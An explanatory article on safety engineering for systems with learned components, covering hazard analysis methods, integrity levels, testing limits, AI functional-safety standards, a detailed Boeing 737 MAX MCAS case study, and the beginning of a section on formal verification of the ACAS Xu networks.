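# Hazard analysis, stakeholder analysis and safety cases for safety-critical systems with AI components

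## How safety-critical systems are assessed, and what changes when a part is learned from data

A safety-critical system is a machine, vehicle or installation whose failure can kill or injure people or damage the environment. Examples include aircraft, cars, chemical plants, railway signals and infusion pumps. The engineers who build these systems look for dangers before an accident happens. They grade the dangers, design and test protections, and write down why they think the system is safe enough to use. In many industries, a regulator or independent assessor then checks their work.

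These methods were developed first for hardware that wears out and later for software that programmers write from a specification. Many newer systems also contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. One example is a neural network that finds pedestrians in a camera image. A learned component does not meet some of the assumptions behind the older methods, and a very simple machine is enough to show which ones.

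### The basic terms, on a powered door

Take a sliding door at the entrance of a shop. A motor moves it and a controller commands the motor. An infrared beam crosses the opening, and the controller stops the door when something interrupts the beam. A force limiter reverses the motor if the door meets resistance. (The door and the numbers attached to it are invented for illustration.)

A *loss* is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, here a crushed hand. *Stakeholders* are people who have an interest in the door or could be harmed by it. They include the customers, the shop owner, the technician who reaches into the mechanism, and a toddler beside the entrance who isn't using the door. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under particular conditions in its surroundings. The door closing at full force without reversing on contact is a hazard even when the gap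 is empty, and it causes an injury when a hand is in the way. The distinction matters because the designer can control the door but not the hand. *Risk* combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. A *safety requirement* is a testable statement of what the system must do, or never do, to keep a hazard under control, such as "the door shall reverse within 0.2 seconds of meeting a resistance of 100 newtons".

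Standards define these words slightly differently. The main general standard in the field is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which covers safety functions built from electrical, electronic and programmable parts. It defines a hazard as any "potential source of harm", which would include the moving door itself. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the identical Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, uses the same definition. In this vocabulary, safety means freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a door can be safe even if it could hurt someone, and somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable.

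The IEC 61508 series ranks the ways to reduce risk. Inherently safe design comes first (a light, slow door), then guards and protective devices (the beam and the limiter), then information for users (a sticker on the glass). *Functional safety*, the part of overall safety that depends on protective functions working correctly when needed, belongs to the second step.

### From stakeholder needs to operation

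The work starts before anyone has a design. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, the international standard for systems engineering processes, puts the definition of stakeholder needs before the definition of system requirements. The needs for the door already conflict, because the owner wants it to close quickly and keep the heat in, while a customer with a walking frame needs it to stay open. If the engineers hear only from the owner, they can do every later step correctly and still build a door that closes too soon for the customer.

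*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, divides the safety lifecycle used in a functional safety assessment into eight steps: hazard analysis, risk assessment, development of mitigations, specification of safety requirements, design, verification and validation, maintenance and monitoring, and certification with its documentation.

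Hazard analysis is a structured search for hazards and their causes, and engineers have several methods for it. *Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) works upward from the parts. The team lists each component, the ways it can fail, and how each failure affects the whole system. The infrared receiver can stick at "blocked", which leaves the door open and the shop cold, or at "clear", which lets the door close on a person. The second failure is dangerous, so the team adds a self-test before every closing. The team normally considers failures one at a time, so FMEA can miss combinations of failures.

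*Fault tree analysis* runs in the opposite direction. The team starts with the loss and works back to its possible causes, joining them with AND and OR gates. A crushed hand requires a hand in the gap AND a beam that misses it AND a limiter that does not act. If the beam fails in one closing out of 1,000, the limiter fails in one out of 10,000, and the two failures are independent, both fail in one closing out of 10 million. But if both devices act through the same controller, one controller fault disables them both, so they fail together at least as often as the controller does.

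A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, applies a list of guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "early" and "late" to each thing the system should do. Combining "close" with "early" describes a door that shuts while a customer is still on the threshold. Combining "open" with "more" describes a door that slides too far and draws a child's fingers into the slot beside the wall. An FMEA of the beam and limiter would miss the second hazard because neither part has failed. A more recent method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), models a system as controllers, control actions and feedback, and looks for commands that create a hazard.

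Risk assessment then sets an *integrity level*, which grades how rigorous development must be based on how bad a failure would be. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function in frequent or continuous use, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and each further level is ten times stricter, up to fewer than one in 100 million hours at SIL 4. Car makers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) and aircraft makers use design assurance levels (DALs) for the same purpose. A door that might injure one hand would probably be graded near the bottom of the scale.

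Integrity levels work differently for hardware and software. Hardware fails at random as it ages, and engineers can estimate how often. Software does not age, and its failures are *systematic*, meaning that they follow deterministically from a cause such as a design mistake, and only a change to the design or the process removes them. A software integrity level therefore mostly sets requirements for how the software is developed and checked, including reviews, coding rules, test coverage and independence between the people who write the code and those who check it, on the assumption that more rigour leaves fewer mistakes.

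Engineers usually draw design and testing as a V. The left branch goes down from needs to components, implementation is at the bottom, and the right branch goes back up, with one test stage for each design stage.

| Design stage, going down | What it contains for the door | Matching test stage, going up |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder needs | People of every size pass through unhurt | Validation: real people use an installed door |
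| System requirements | The door reverses within 0.2 seconds of meeting 100 newtons | System test: a gauge in the gap measures force and time |
| Architecture | Beam and limiter stop the motor through separate circuits | Integration test: testers disable the beam and check that the limiter still acts |
| Component design | Receiver output switches to "blocked" when no light arrives | Component test: testers cover the receiver |

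*Verification* checks whether the system meets its specification, and *validation* checks whether the specification suits the real purpose. If the specification puts the beam one metre above the floor and the installer puts it there, the system passes verification, but it fails validation because a toddler's hand can pass underneath. Once the system is in operation, somebody has to clean the lens, record incidents and repeat part of the analysis whenever the design changes. In many industries the developer also assembles a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

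The V-model depends on an unbroken chain from each harm to a test. An assessor can start from the crushed hand and trace it to the hazard, the requirement on force and time, the lines of code that implement that requirement, and the test that exercises those lines.

### What failure-free testing can show

It may seem that enough testing could replace all of this. Suppose a tester runs *n* independent trials, each with the same unknown probability of failure *p*, and sees no failures. A run that clean has probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the true failure probability is below *p*, the tester needs this number to be at most 5%:

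(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7/*p*. If the developers then repair the software, strictly speaking the count starts again with the new version.

Testing the door this way is practical. SIL 1 allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, so the test requires 300,000 failure-free hours, which a hundred doors running day and night can accumulate in about four months. The usual target for catastrophic failures in aviation is one in a billion hours. By the same formula, that target requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years for a single machine.

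Butler and Finelli worked through this problem at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They used a somewhat stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. They calculated that the first failure would take, on average, over a million years to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

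They also examined the obvious alternatives. One is to extrapolate from how much more reliable a program becomes as its developers remove bugs. In an experiment they reanalysed, the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 over six bug removals. If that trend continued perfectly, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. (The match with the figure above is a coincidence.) Another alternative is to run several separately written programs and let them vote. In theory, this works only if the programs fail independently, the same condition as in the fault tree, and Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low failure rates.

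They did find an exception. Testing can reach the target in 1.3 years if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. This exception doesn't apply to flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second. Littlewood likewise concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

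Confidence in the most critical conventional software therefore has to come mainly from the V-model's chain of specifications, reviews and code analysis, with testing in support. The arithmetic that rules out proof by testing also means that nobody can measure whether SIL 4 rigour delivers SIL 4 failure rates until the software has been in service for years. But reviewers can at least read a written specification and compare the code with it.

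### What a learned component breaks

Suppose the owner replaces the infrared beam with a camera because the beam missed small hands. A neural network trained on thousands of labelled pictures now detects whether anything is in the gap. It may well be the better detector, but it also removes a step from the safety argument.

The learned component has no written specification. No line in the network states that a child's hand in a dark glove counts as an obstruction; the training data either includes pictures of gloved hands or it doesn't. According to the National Academies, the training examples are the specification, and it is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Engineers rely on smoothness between the examples, hoping that an input between two known pictures will get an answer between the two known answers. In Finding 3-4, the National Academies recommend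 specifying such components by the amount of training data and the dimensions along which it must vary. For the door, those might be hand size, skin tone, clothing, light and angle. This gives engineers something to write in the empty row of the V, but it describes the training data rather than the resulting behaviour.

The network is also hard to check against a formal property, because nobody knows how to state "there is a hand in this image" in terms of pixels. Formal methods exist for narrower properties, such as the effect of very small changes to an image, but according to the study they do not scale to large networks. Verification therefore relies on testing, which has the limits just described.

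Engineers usually design the protections in conventional software so that they do not interfere with each other, and test each one separately. TR 5469 points out that this is harder in a trained network, where the protections are mixed together. If the door maker adds a thousand pictures of gloved hands to the training data to fix one weakness, retraining may also change how the network responds to bare hands, and no one can identify which part of the network contains the fix.

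Finding 3-1 is that learned components have significant error rates, partly because sensors cannot detect everything and partly because learning is statistical. A bug in a conventional program causes the same failure each time the same input is given, and the developer can find the faulty line. A trained network may be wrong on a small percentage of pictures even when there is no bug. Training also favours common cases, because getting them right reduces the average error most. At the door, the network will tend to work worst for people who appear least often in the data, perhaps someone with a prosthetic hand. This disparity doesn't show in a single accuracy figure, and it is a reason to list the stakeholders before collecting the pictures. Finding 3-8 is that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, since they discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent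 performance across all operating conditions.

A model can also be accurate for the wrong reason. The study describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background to identify bears. A door camera might similarly rely on sleeves to recognise hands. Finding 3-6 therefore calls for tests for such shortcuts, such as changing a picture's background and checking whether the answer changes. Models are also vulnerable to deliberate attacks. When the study appeared, the best systems on RobustBench, a public benchmark of resistance to small, hostile changes in an image, had accuracy not much above 70%.

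Since errors will happen, the rest of the system has to allow for them. Under Findings 3-2 and 3-5, the system should act cautiously when it is unsure, which requires the learned part to supply a calibrated measure of its own uncertainty. Calibrated means, for example, that when the network gives a 99% probability that the gap is clear, the gap is clear 99 times in 100. The controller can then close at full speed when that probability is high and slowly when it is not. Traditional safety engineering instead tries to remove uncertainty beforehand.

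The hardest problem is conditions the engineers did not anticipate. Every safety argument applies to an *operational design domain*, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. A learned component can encounter *distribution shift*, a difference between its training data and the data it receives in use. The study gives three sources: the training data left gaps in the intended domain, the data came from a simulation that differs from reality, or rare cases became common, as when a hospital with a different mix of patients adopts a system trained elsewhere. A detector can raise an alarm when the input is unfamiliar, but networks tend to learn only the features they need for their training task, so the detector cannot notice a new object that differs from the known ones only in other features. Engineers can test the detector on known unusual cases held back from training, but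 this assumes that future unusual cases will resemble them, and Finding 3-7 is that nobody can check that assumption before deployment.

This undermines the 3/*p* rule as well. The rule requires that the trials resemble real use and that the system stays the same. If the test pictures come from summer and the door opens in winter, a million clean trials are little evidence of how the system handles mittens. Retraining adds a second problem. Under Finding 3-3, systems in open-ended surroundings should collect new cases and retrain on them. This keeps the network current, but each retraining produces a different network, so the earlier clean trials no longer count in full. A developer who never retrains keeps the test record, but real use gradually stops resembling the trials. The study does not resolve this tension, and it may have no general solution.

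The National Academies propose instead to build the V around a catalogue of scenarios. The designers divide the operational domain into situations, set an accuracy target for each according to how serious an error there would be, and plot accuracy against the amount of data to estimate how much more they need. A separate team specifies and collects the test data, so that one group's blind spots do not affect both the training and test sets. The study calls this approach promising, which is about right, because it deals well with rare situations that someone has listed but still depends on the assumption in Finding 3-7 for the others. The findings are a committee's judgement rather than measurements of accident rates, though most follow quite directly from how statistical learning works.

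### Which AI the existing standards can cover

Many functional-safety standards do not cover learned components, and some forbid AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 defines three classes of AI technology. In *Class I*, developers can build and review the AI using existing functional-safety standards. In *Class II*, those standards cover only part of what safety requires, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that close the gap. In *Class III*, developers cannot close the gap, and no suitable set of methods was known at the time of publication. One product can span several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I while the trained model is Class II or III.

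A second scale grades how the system uses the AI. Applied to the door, it would come out roughly as follows.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | At the door |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make automated decisions | The network stops the door |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, makes no automated decisions | The network monitors the limiter for wear |
| B1 | Development tool; the resulting function can make automated decisions | An AI tool produces the stopping logic |
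| B2 | Development tool; the resulting function makes no automated decisions | An AI tool helps to build a wear indicator |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | The network predicts crowds and holds the door open, so the beam has less to do |
| D | No effect on the safety function, thanks to strict separation | The network counts customers on its own computer |

At level D, existing standards suffice for all three classes because the AI is kept separate from the safety function. At every other level, Class II needs the additional requirements, Class III has no accepted route, and the AI may learn only during development.

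The border between Class II and Class III matters most, and it is the most subjective part of the scheme. It depends on whether suitable extra methods exist, and two competent assessors could judge that differently for the same camera. To guide this judgement, the technical report ties the data to the hazard analysis through four questions: whether every safety-relevant scenario has matching data, whether the test data cover all reasonable variations of each risky situation, whether they are large and diverse enough, and whether the results stay stable when an input changes in ways that a human would consider irrelevant. These are good questions for the door camera, but they test the completeness of the data only against the listed hazards, and a hazard missing from the list will be missing from the data too.

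An easier solution for the door is to keep the force limiter, a simple device that needs no AI and reverses the motor on contact. With it in place, an error by the network causes a bump rather than the loss of a hand, so safety depends much less on the network. This works because the door is safe when it stops, an option that an aircraft in flight does not have.

TR 5469 only gives guidance, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to contain requirements. According to the *Artificial intelligence* project page of DIN, the German standards institute, Part 1 covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, always alongside the existing standards. Part 1 became a registered project in May 2024 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*). ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains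 the examples, on 11 April 2026. In late May 2026, *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (Belliardi, 2026), by the secretary of the IEC committee concerned, listed all three parts as still in progress, together with a third edition of IEC 61508. *ISO/IEC TS 22440* (2026), a notice from the safety consultancy Reynolds & Moore for a webinar on 30 June 2026, still described a draft whose content could change.

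The car industry already has a published specification for AI systems, ISO/PAS 8800. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains how it works alongside two other standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, because a sensor or specification was inadequate for the conditions. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle, which keeps the V-model but runs it repeatedly, starting with a safety argument and AI safety requirements and then moving to data and training. Developers derive those requirements partly from the usual sources, such as safety analyses and a definition of the possible inputs, and partly from shortcomings that can be found only once the cars are on the road.

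## The Boeing 737 MAX: hazard analysis of conventional software

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused a flight-control function to push the nose down repeatedly. The function contained no machine learning and had a written specification. The accidents are a useful baseline for learned components because they show how hazard analysis can go wrong even with the kind of software it was designed for.

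### What the software did

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, first certified in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines in redesigned housings, and found during development that these raised the nose when the aircraft flew at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. (Beyond a certain angle, the wing stalls and loses lift.) After the crashes, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from NASA, the FAA and nine foreign authorities, to examine the certification. The team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), states that the new design risked failing the FAA's handling requirements at high speed without corrective software.

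Boeing's correction was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose angle tips the nose up or down. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, describes its behaviour in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), and it amounts to four rules:

1. Become active when the autopilot is off, the flaps are fully retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeds a threshold that depends on speed.
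2. Move the stabiliser to push the nose down.
3. When the angle of attack falls below the threshold, move the stabiliser back.
4. Stop if the pilot uses the trim switches on the control wheel, but start again after five seconds if the angle is still too high.

The software appears to have followed these rules on both accident flights. The rules contained no check on whether the measured angle was true.

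### From severity class to permitted probability

Aircraft makers usually organise this work around two documents from the standards body SAE International, ARP4754A for the development of aircraft and systems and ARP4761 for their safety assessment. The assessment starts with a *functional hazard assessment*. Engineers list what each function does and ask what happens if it stops working, works incorrectly or operates when it should not. They describe the effect of each failure on the aircraft, its crew and its passengers in each phase of flight, then assign a severity class. The class determines the permitted probability of the failure and the design assurance level (DAL).

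| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Reduced control or redundancy, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew that may no longer cope, a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

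A single failure, however unlikely, must also never cause a catastrophic condition. The engineers then use fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis to check whether the proposed architecture can meet these targets, and later whether the finished system does. The same classes apply to avionics that contain a neural network.

If the engineers set a failure's class one step too low, they allow the failure to happen a hundred times as often and hold the software to a less rigorous standard. They may also leave out a backup that the correct class would have required.

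### Why Boeing classed an unwanted activation as "major"

Boeing considered the hazard that occurred. The NTSB found that Boeing's assessment included MCAS activating without cause and moving the stabiliser as far as the software allowed. Boeing classed this hazard as major in normal flight. It reasoned that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the nose dropping or the control column growing heavy, and would counter the movement with the column or the trim switches. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the existing procedure, which includes cutting electrical power to the trim motor with two switches.

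FAA guidance supported this reasoning. An FAA flight-test guide said that the pilot could be assumed to take "immediate action" to relieve heavy control forces. Test guidance often allowed one second for recognising a failure and three more for reacting. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, manufacturers had come to design on the assumption that pilots would respond within these four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move a little over one degree, which Boeing expected a pilot to manage easily.

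The reviewers found no study that supported the four seconds. The three-second part went back at least to a 1968 circular on autopilots, written at a time when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer times, even for events the pilots were expecting. A test pilot waiting for a known failure is also in a very different position from an airline pilot on a routine flight.

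Boeing also tested the assumption in a simulator. Its engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would, and pilots responded, but the engineers did not simulate a fault that would cause this movement. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produces alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The test pilots therefore faced one clear symptom, while the accident crews faced several that pointed to different checklists.

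A short calculation (not Boeing's) shows how much the argument asked of pilots. Suppose that an unwanted activation destroys the aircraft whenever the crew mishandles it, which happens with probability *q*. The total should stay below one in a billion per hour, while a major condition may occur once in 100,000 hours:

10⁻⁵ × *q* ≤ 10⁻⁹, which gives *q* ≤ 10⁻⁴

Crews would have to handle the failure correctly 9,999 times out of 10,000, and there was no accepted way to check that figure. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry, quoted by the NTSB, found no available method for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design.

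### Why one sensor was enough

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. Comparing their readings would have been simple, but the major classification did not require it, because a single failure is allowed to cause a major condition and Boeing counted on the crew to deal with the effects. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this broke Boeing's own instructions for safe design, which, like IEC 61508, ranked protection by design above reliance on people.

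The certification process made the weakness harder to see. Because the 737 MAX was a modification of an approved aircraft, the FAA's Changed Product Rule required Boeing to assess only the parts it changed and the parts those changes affected. The sensors were in neither group, since they were the same as on the previous model and MCAS did not affect them. The rule did not cover unchanged parts that could affect new ones, such as the sensors that fed data to MCAS.

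Boeing also had an aircraft-level analysis of single and multiple failures. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it covered only the worst combination, in which one sensor had failed and the other gave false readings. That combination was already catastrophic without MCAS, so Boeing saw no need to revise the analysis when it added the system. A single false reading had been much less serious on the older aircraft, and nobody reassessed its effect on the MAX.

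Boeing treated one MCAS failure condition as hazardous when it occurred in a part of the flight envelope that aircraft rarely enter, which set a probability limit of one in 10 million. To meet the limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of failure by one in 1,000, the chance of the aircraft being in that part of the envelope. The equipment itself then had to meet a target of only one in 10,000. The reviewers objected that FAA guidance provided the one in 1,000 figure for choosing flight tests, and that using it in this calculation was not standard practice.

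### The change that Boeing did not fully reassess

The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed. During flight testing, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 it decided to extend MCAS to those conditions. The air exerts less force on the stabiliser at low speed, so MCAS had to move it further to have the same effect. Sources usually give the movement per activation as 0.6 degrees for the original version and 2.5 degrees for the final one. The larger figure fits the flight recordings. The first activations on the two accident flights lasted 10 and 9 seconds, which at 0.27 degrees per second comes to 2.7 and 2.4 degrees.

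This increase made the outcome of a single activation depend on how soon the pilot intervened. At the same rate, a movement limited to 0.6 degrees stops by itself after about two seconds, before anyone expects the pilot to react, while a movement of 2.5 degrees continues for nine seconds. The four-second assumption had therefore mattered little for a single activation of the first version, but it became central in the second.

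According to the NTSB, Boeing had pilots re-evaluate the hazard in a motion simulator and kept its classification. However, the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had last updated the system safety assessment for Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The reviewers found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the low-speed addition required no new assessment.

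Boeing also concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, reasoning that the crew would return the aircraft to balance after each. If the crew only partly restored the balance, each new activation would start from a worse position. Rule 4 allowed this to continue as long as the sensor reading stayed too high.

### The two accidents

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS activated on the next flight, and the crew struggled with the aircraft until a third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and had them use the cutout switches. They landed safely. The captain reported the warnings he had seen, but not the use of the switches, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of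 the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

The next morning, the same aircraft took off as flight 610 with a different crew. The stick shaker began during take-off, and the left and right instruments disagreed about speed and altitude. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. They corrected with the trim switches, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS under rule 1, then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The crew did not fully counter the last few activations, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

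The FAA responded on 7 November with an emergency directive that described the symptoms of a false reading and told crews to turn off electric trim with the cutout switches and leave it off. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 suddenly read 59 degrees higher than the right one. After two MCAS activations, the crew appears to have used the cutout switches as directed. But the nose was still trimmed down, and without electric power the pilots had to correct this by turning a wheel by hand, which becomes harder as speed and imbalance increase. About half a minute before the crash, the recorder showed two brief electric corrections, consistent with the crew having restored power. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

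Three crews are known to have encountered the failure, and two of them lost their aircraft. Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews mishandle it. But if crews mishandled it only once in 10,000 times, independently of each other, the probability of at least two losses in three flights would be about 3 in 100 million.

Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give causes other than the design. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT) addressed recommendations in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) to seven organisations, including the airline, two maintenance companies, Boeing and the FAA. According to Euronews (2019), the report attributed the Lion Air crash to a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. An advance copy also stated that Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after earlier faults and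 that 31 pages were missing from the October maintenance logs, according to the *South China Morning Post* article *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*. Ethiopia's final report of December 2022 blamed MCAS and its false input. The NTSB publicly objected that the Ethiopian report gave too little attention to the crew's performance.

These disputes matter for assigning responsibility, but they do little to excuse the hazard analysis. An analysis of a fleet that will fly all over the world for decades has to allow for sensors that fail, mechanics who make mistakes and crews who perform worse than others. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would".

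### The people missing from the analysis

The most important missing stakeholders were the airline pilots. They were supposed to be the main protection against an MCAS failure, but Boeing did not tell them that MCAS existed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the draft operating manual had described the function and that Boeing removed the description in early 2016, around the time of Revision D. No formal process ensured that specialists in safety, training and human factors agreed. As a result, the FAA board responsible for pilot training was not fully aware of the function and could not properly judge what training pilots needed.

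The pilots in Boeing's simulators were test pilots, and the reviewers concluded that neither they nor the FAA's evaluation pilots represented airline pilots. Boeing also assumed that its customers' crews would already know the previous 737. But some airlines, such as Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737, and some new pilots went straight to it. The first officer of flight 302 had 207 hours on 737s and had held his commercial licence for about three months.

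Nobody identified MCAS as needing human-factors scrutiny, so nobody designed a human-factors test for it. More generally, US rules required manufacturers to plan for errors by flight crews but not for errors by mechanics during maintenance.

The FAA received only partial information about MCAS. Boeing employees with delegated authority carried out much of the certification on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA eventually delegated the MCAS safety documents to them too. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The description of MCAS was spread over several documents, and the summaries that Boeing submitted left out important assumptions. The reviewers believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. This can't be verified, but it is fairly persuasive given how simple the eventual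 repair was.

### Did the method fail, or did Boeing apply it badly?

There is plenty of evidence that Boeing applied hazard analysis badly. ARP4754A contained guidance on modified systems, and Boeing had chosen to follow it, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found numerous places where the company's process did not meet the standard's objectives. Boeing reused parts of the old aircraft's safety assessment without checking closely enough whether they still applied to the MAX. The reviewers also had the impression that engineers used hazard assessments to record a design they had already chosen rather than to shape it.

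Defenders of the method can argue that it could plausibly have worked with techniques that existed in 2016. Engineers could have simulated a false angle-of-attack reading, with all the alerts it would trigger, and tested ordinary airline pilots. If some of the pilots had lost control, Boeing would have had to raise the hazard's classification. If the new classification had been catastrophic, the ban on single failures would have required a second sensor.

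The opposing case starts with Boeing's assumptions about pilots, which came from official guidance. The NTSB found the assumptions consistent with that guidance and warned that the same process was still in use for other aircraft. Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the aircraft complied with the regulations. The House committee's majority staff argued that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. The argument is weaker because the joint reviewers questioned whether the aircraft met several specific rules, including those on stall behaviour and the flight manual.

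Poor application of the method explains most of what happened, but the method also has a weakness that made the errors hard to correct. The severity class depended on an untested assumption about how pilots would behave, and the class then determined how closely anyone examined the function. An optimistic assumption therefore led to a lower class and less scrutiny, which made anyone less likely to discover the error. A careful team can avoid this by testing the assumption first, but the guidance in 2016 did not require such a test. Methods that model the crew as part of the system, such as STPA, make the assumption easier to see, but they cannot supply the missing data on how pilots behave.

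### What changed afterwards

Boeing's repair addressed both the single sensor and the repeated activations. In its October 2019 statement on the Indonesian report, Boeing said MCAS would now activate only if both sensors agreed, would respond only once to a false reading, and would never command more than pilots could override with the control column. With these changes, a flight crew no longer has to diagnose the failure within seconds.

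Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose to the FAA the workings and failure modes of systems that act on the flight controls without a pilot's command. It also requires the FAA to review the human-factors assumptions behind a critical design feature before delegating the safety findings. Of all the changes, this restriction on delegation most directly addresses the central problem, provided that the FAA has enough specialists to do the reviews, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had found very few.

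SAE International published revised editions of both standards, ARP4761A and ARP4754B, in December 2023. ARP4761A puts more emphasis on assessing the whole aircraft and adds a method for tracing *cascading effects*, in which one failure spreads through several systems. For the 737 MAX, this method should connect a false angle-of-attack reading to MCAS, the stick shaker and the disagreement alerts in one analysis. But manufacturers already had guidance on interactions, and the new edition will help only if they repeat the analysis after late design changes.

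The FAA's August 2024 system-safety rule replaced requirements that the joint reviewers had called out of date. An advisory group had recommended the update more than 20 years earlier. The rule sets out the four-class logic more clearly in US regulation, explicitly prohibits catastrophic conditions caused by a single failure, and sets stricter limits on hidden failures. The single-failure prohibition would not by itself have stopped the original MCAS, because Boeing had classed its unwanted activation as major rather than catastrophic.

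## ACAS Xu: a collision-avoidance neural network checked by proof

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a planned successor to TCAS, the collision-warning system that large airliners carry. Its variant for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises an aircraft how to turn when another one (the *intruder*) comes too close. Researchers built a prototype of ACAS Xu from neural networks, which became a standard test case for *formal verification*, proving that a program has a stated property for every input in a range. Such a proof would avoid the limits of failure-free testing, but it needs a precise statement of what the network should do. ACAS Xu is one of the few learned systems that come close to having such a statement.

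### A lookup table and 45 small networks

The developers of ACAS Xu modelled encounters between two aircraft as a decision problem under uncertainty and had a computer calculate scores for the possible advisories in each situation, rather than writing avoidance rules by hand. The resulting lookup table was over 2 GB according to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), or 4 GB according to slides by Pagetti (2023). *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) explains that the table was too large for the avionics of the time.

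The table has seven inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system issues whichever of five advisories has the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed, a weak left or right turn is 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn is 3 degrees per second.

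The researchers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of separation. Each network takes the other five inputs and returns five scores. It has 300 hidden units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters, and all 45 networks fit into less than 3 MB. Splitting the table among small networks also kept the running time equal to that of a table lookup.

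Most learned components have an incomplete specification, but here engineers can compare the network's answers with the table's. In slides on certification, Pagetti (2022) called ACAS Xu the "simplest situation" for this reason. However, the table covers only a finite grid of situations, and a network also gives answers between them. Developers had tested the avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, and in simulation the networks performed as well as the table. Katz and colleagues argued that such tests could not rule out a wrong answer between the samples.

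### How Reluplex searches every input in a region

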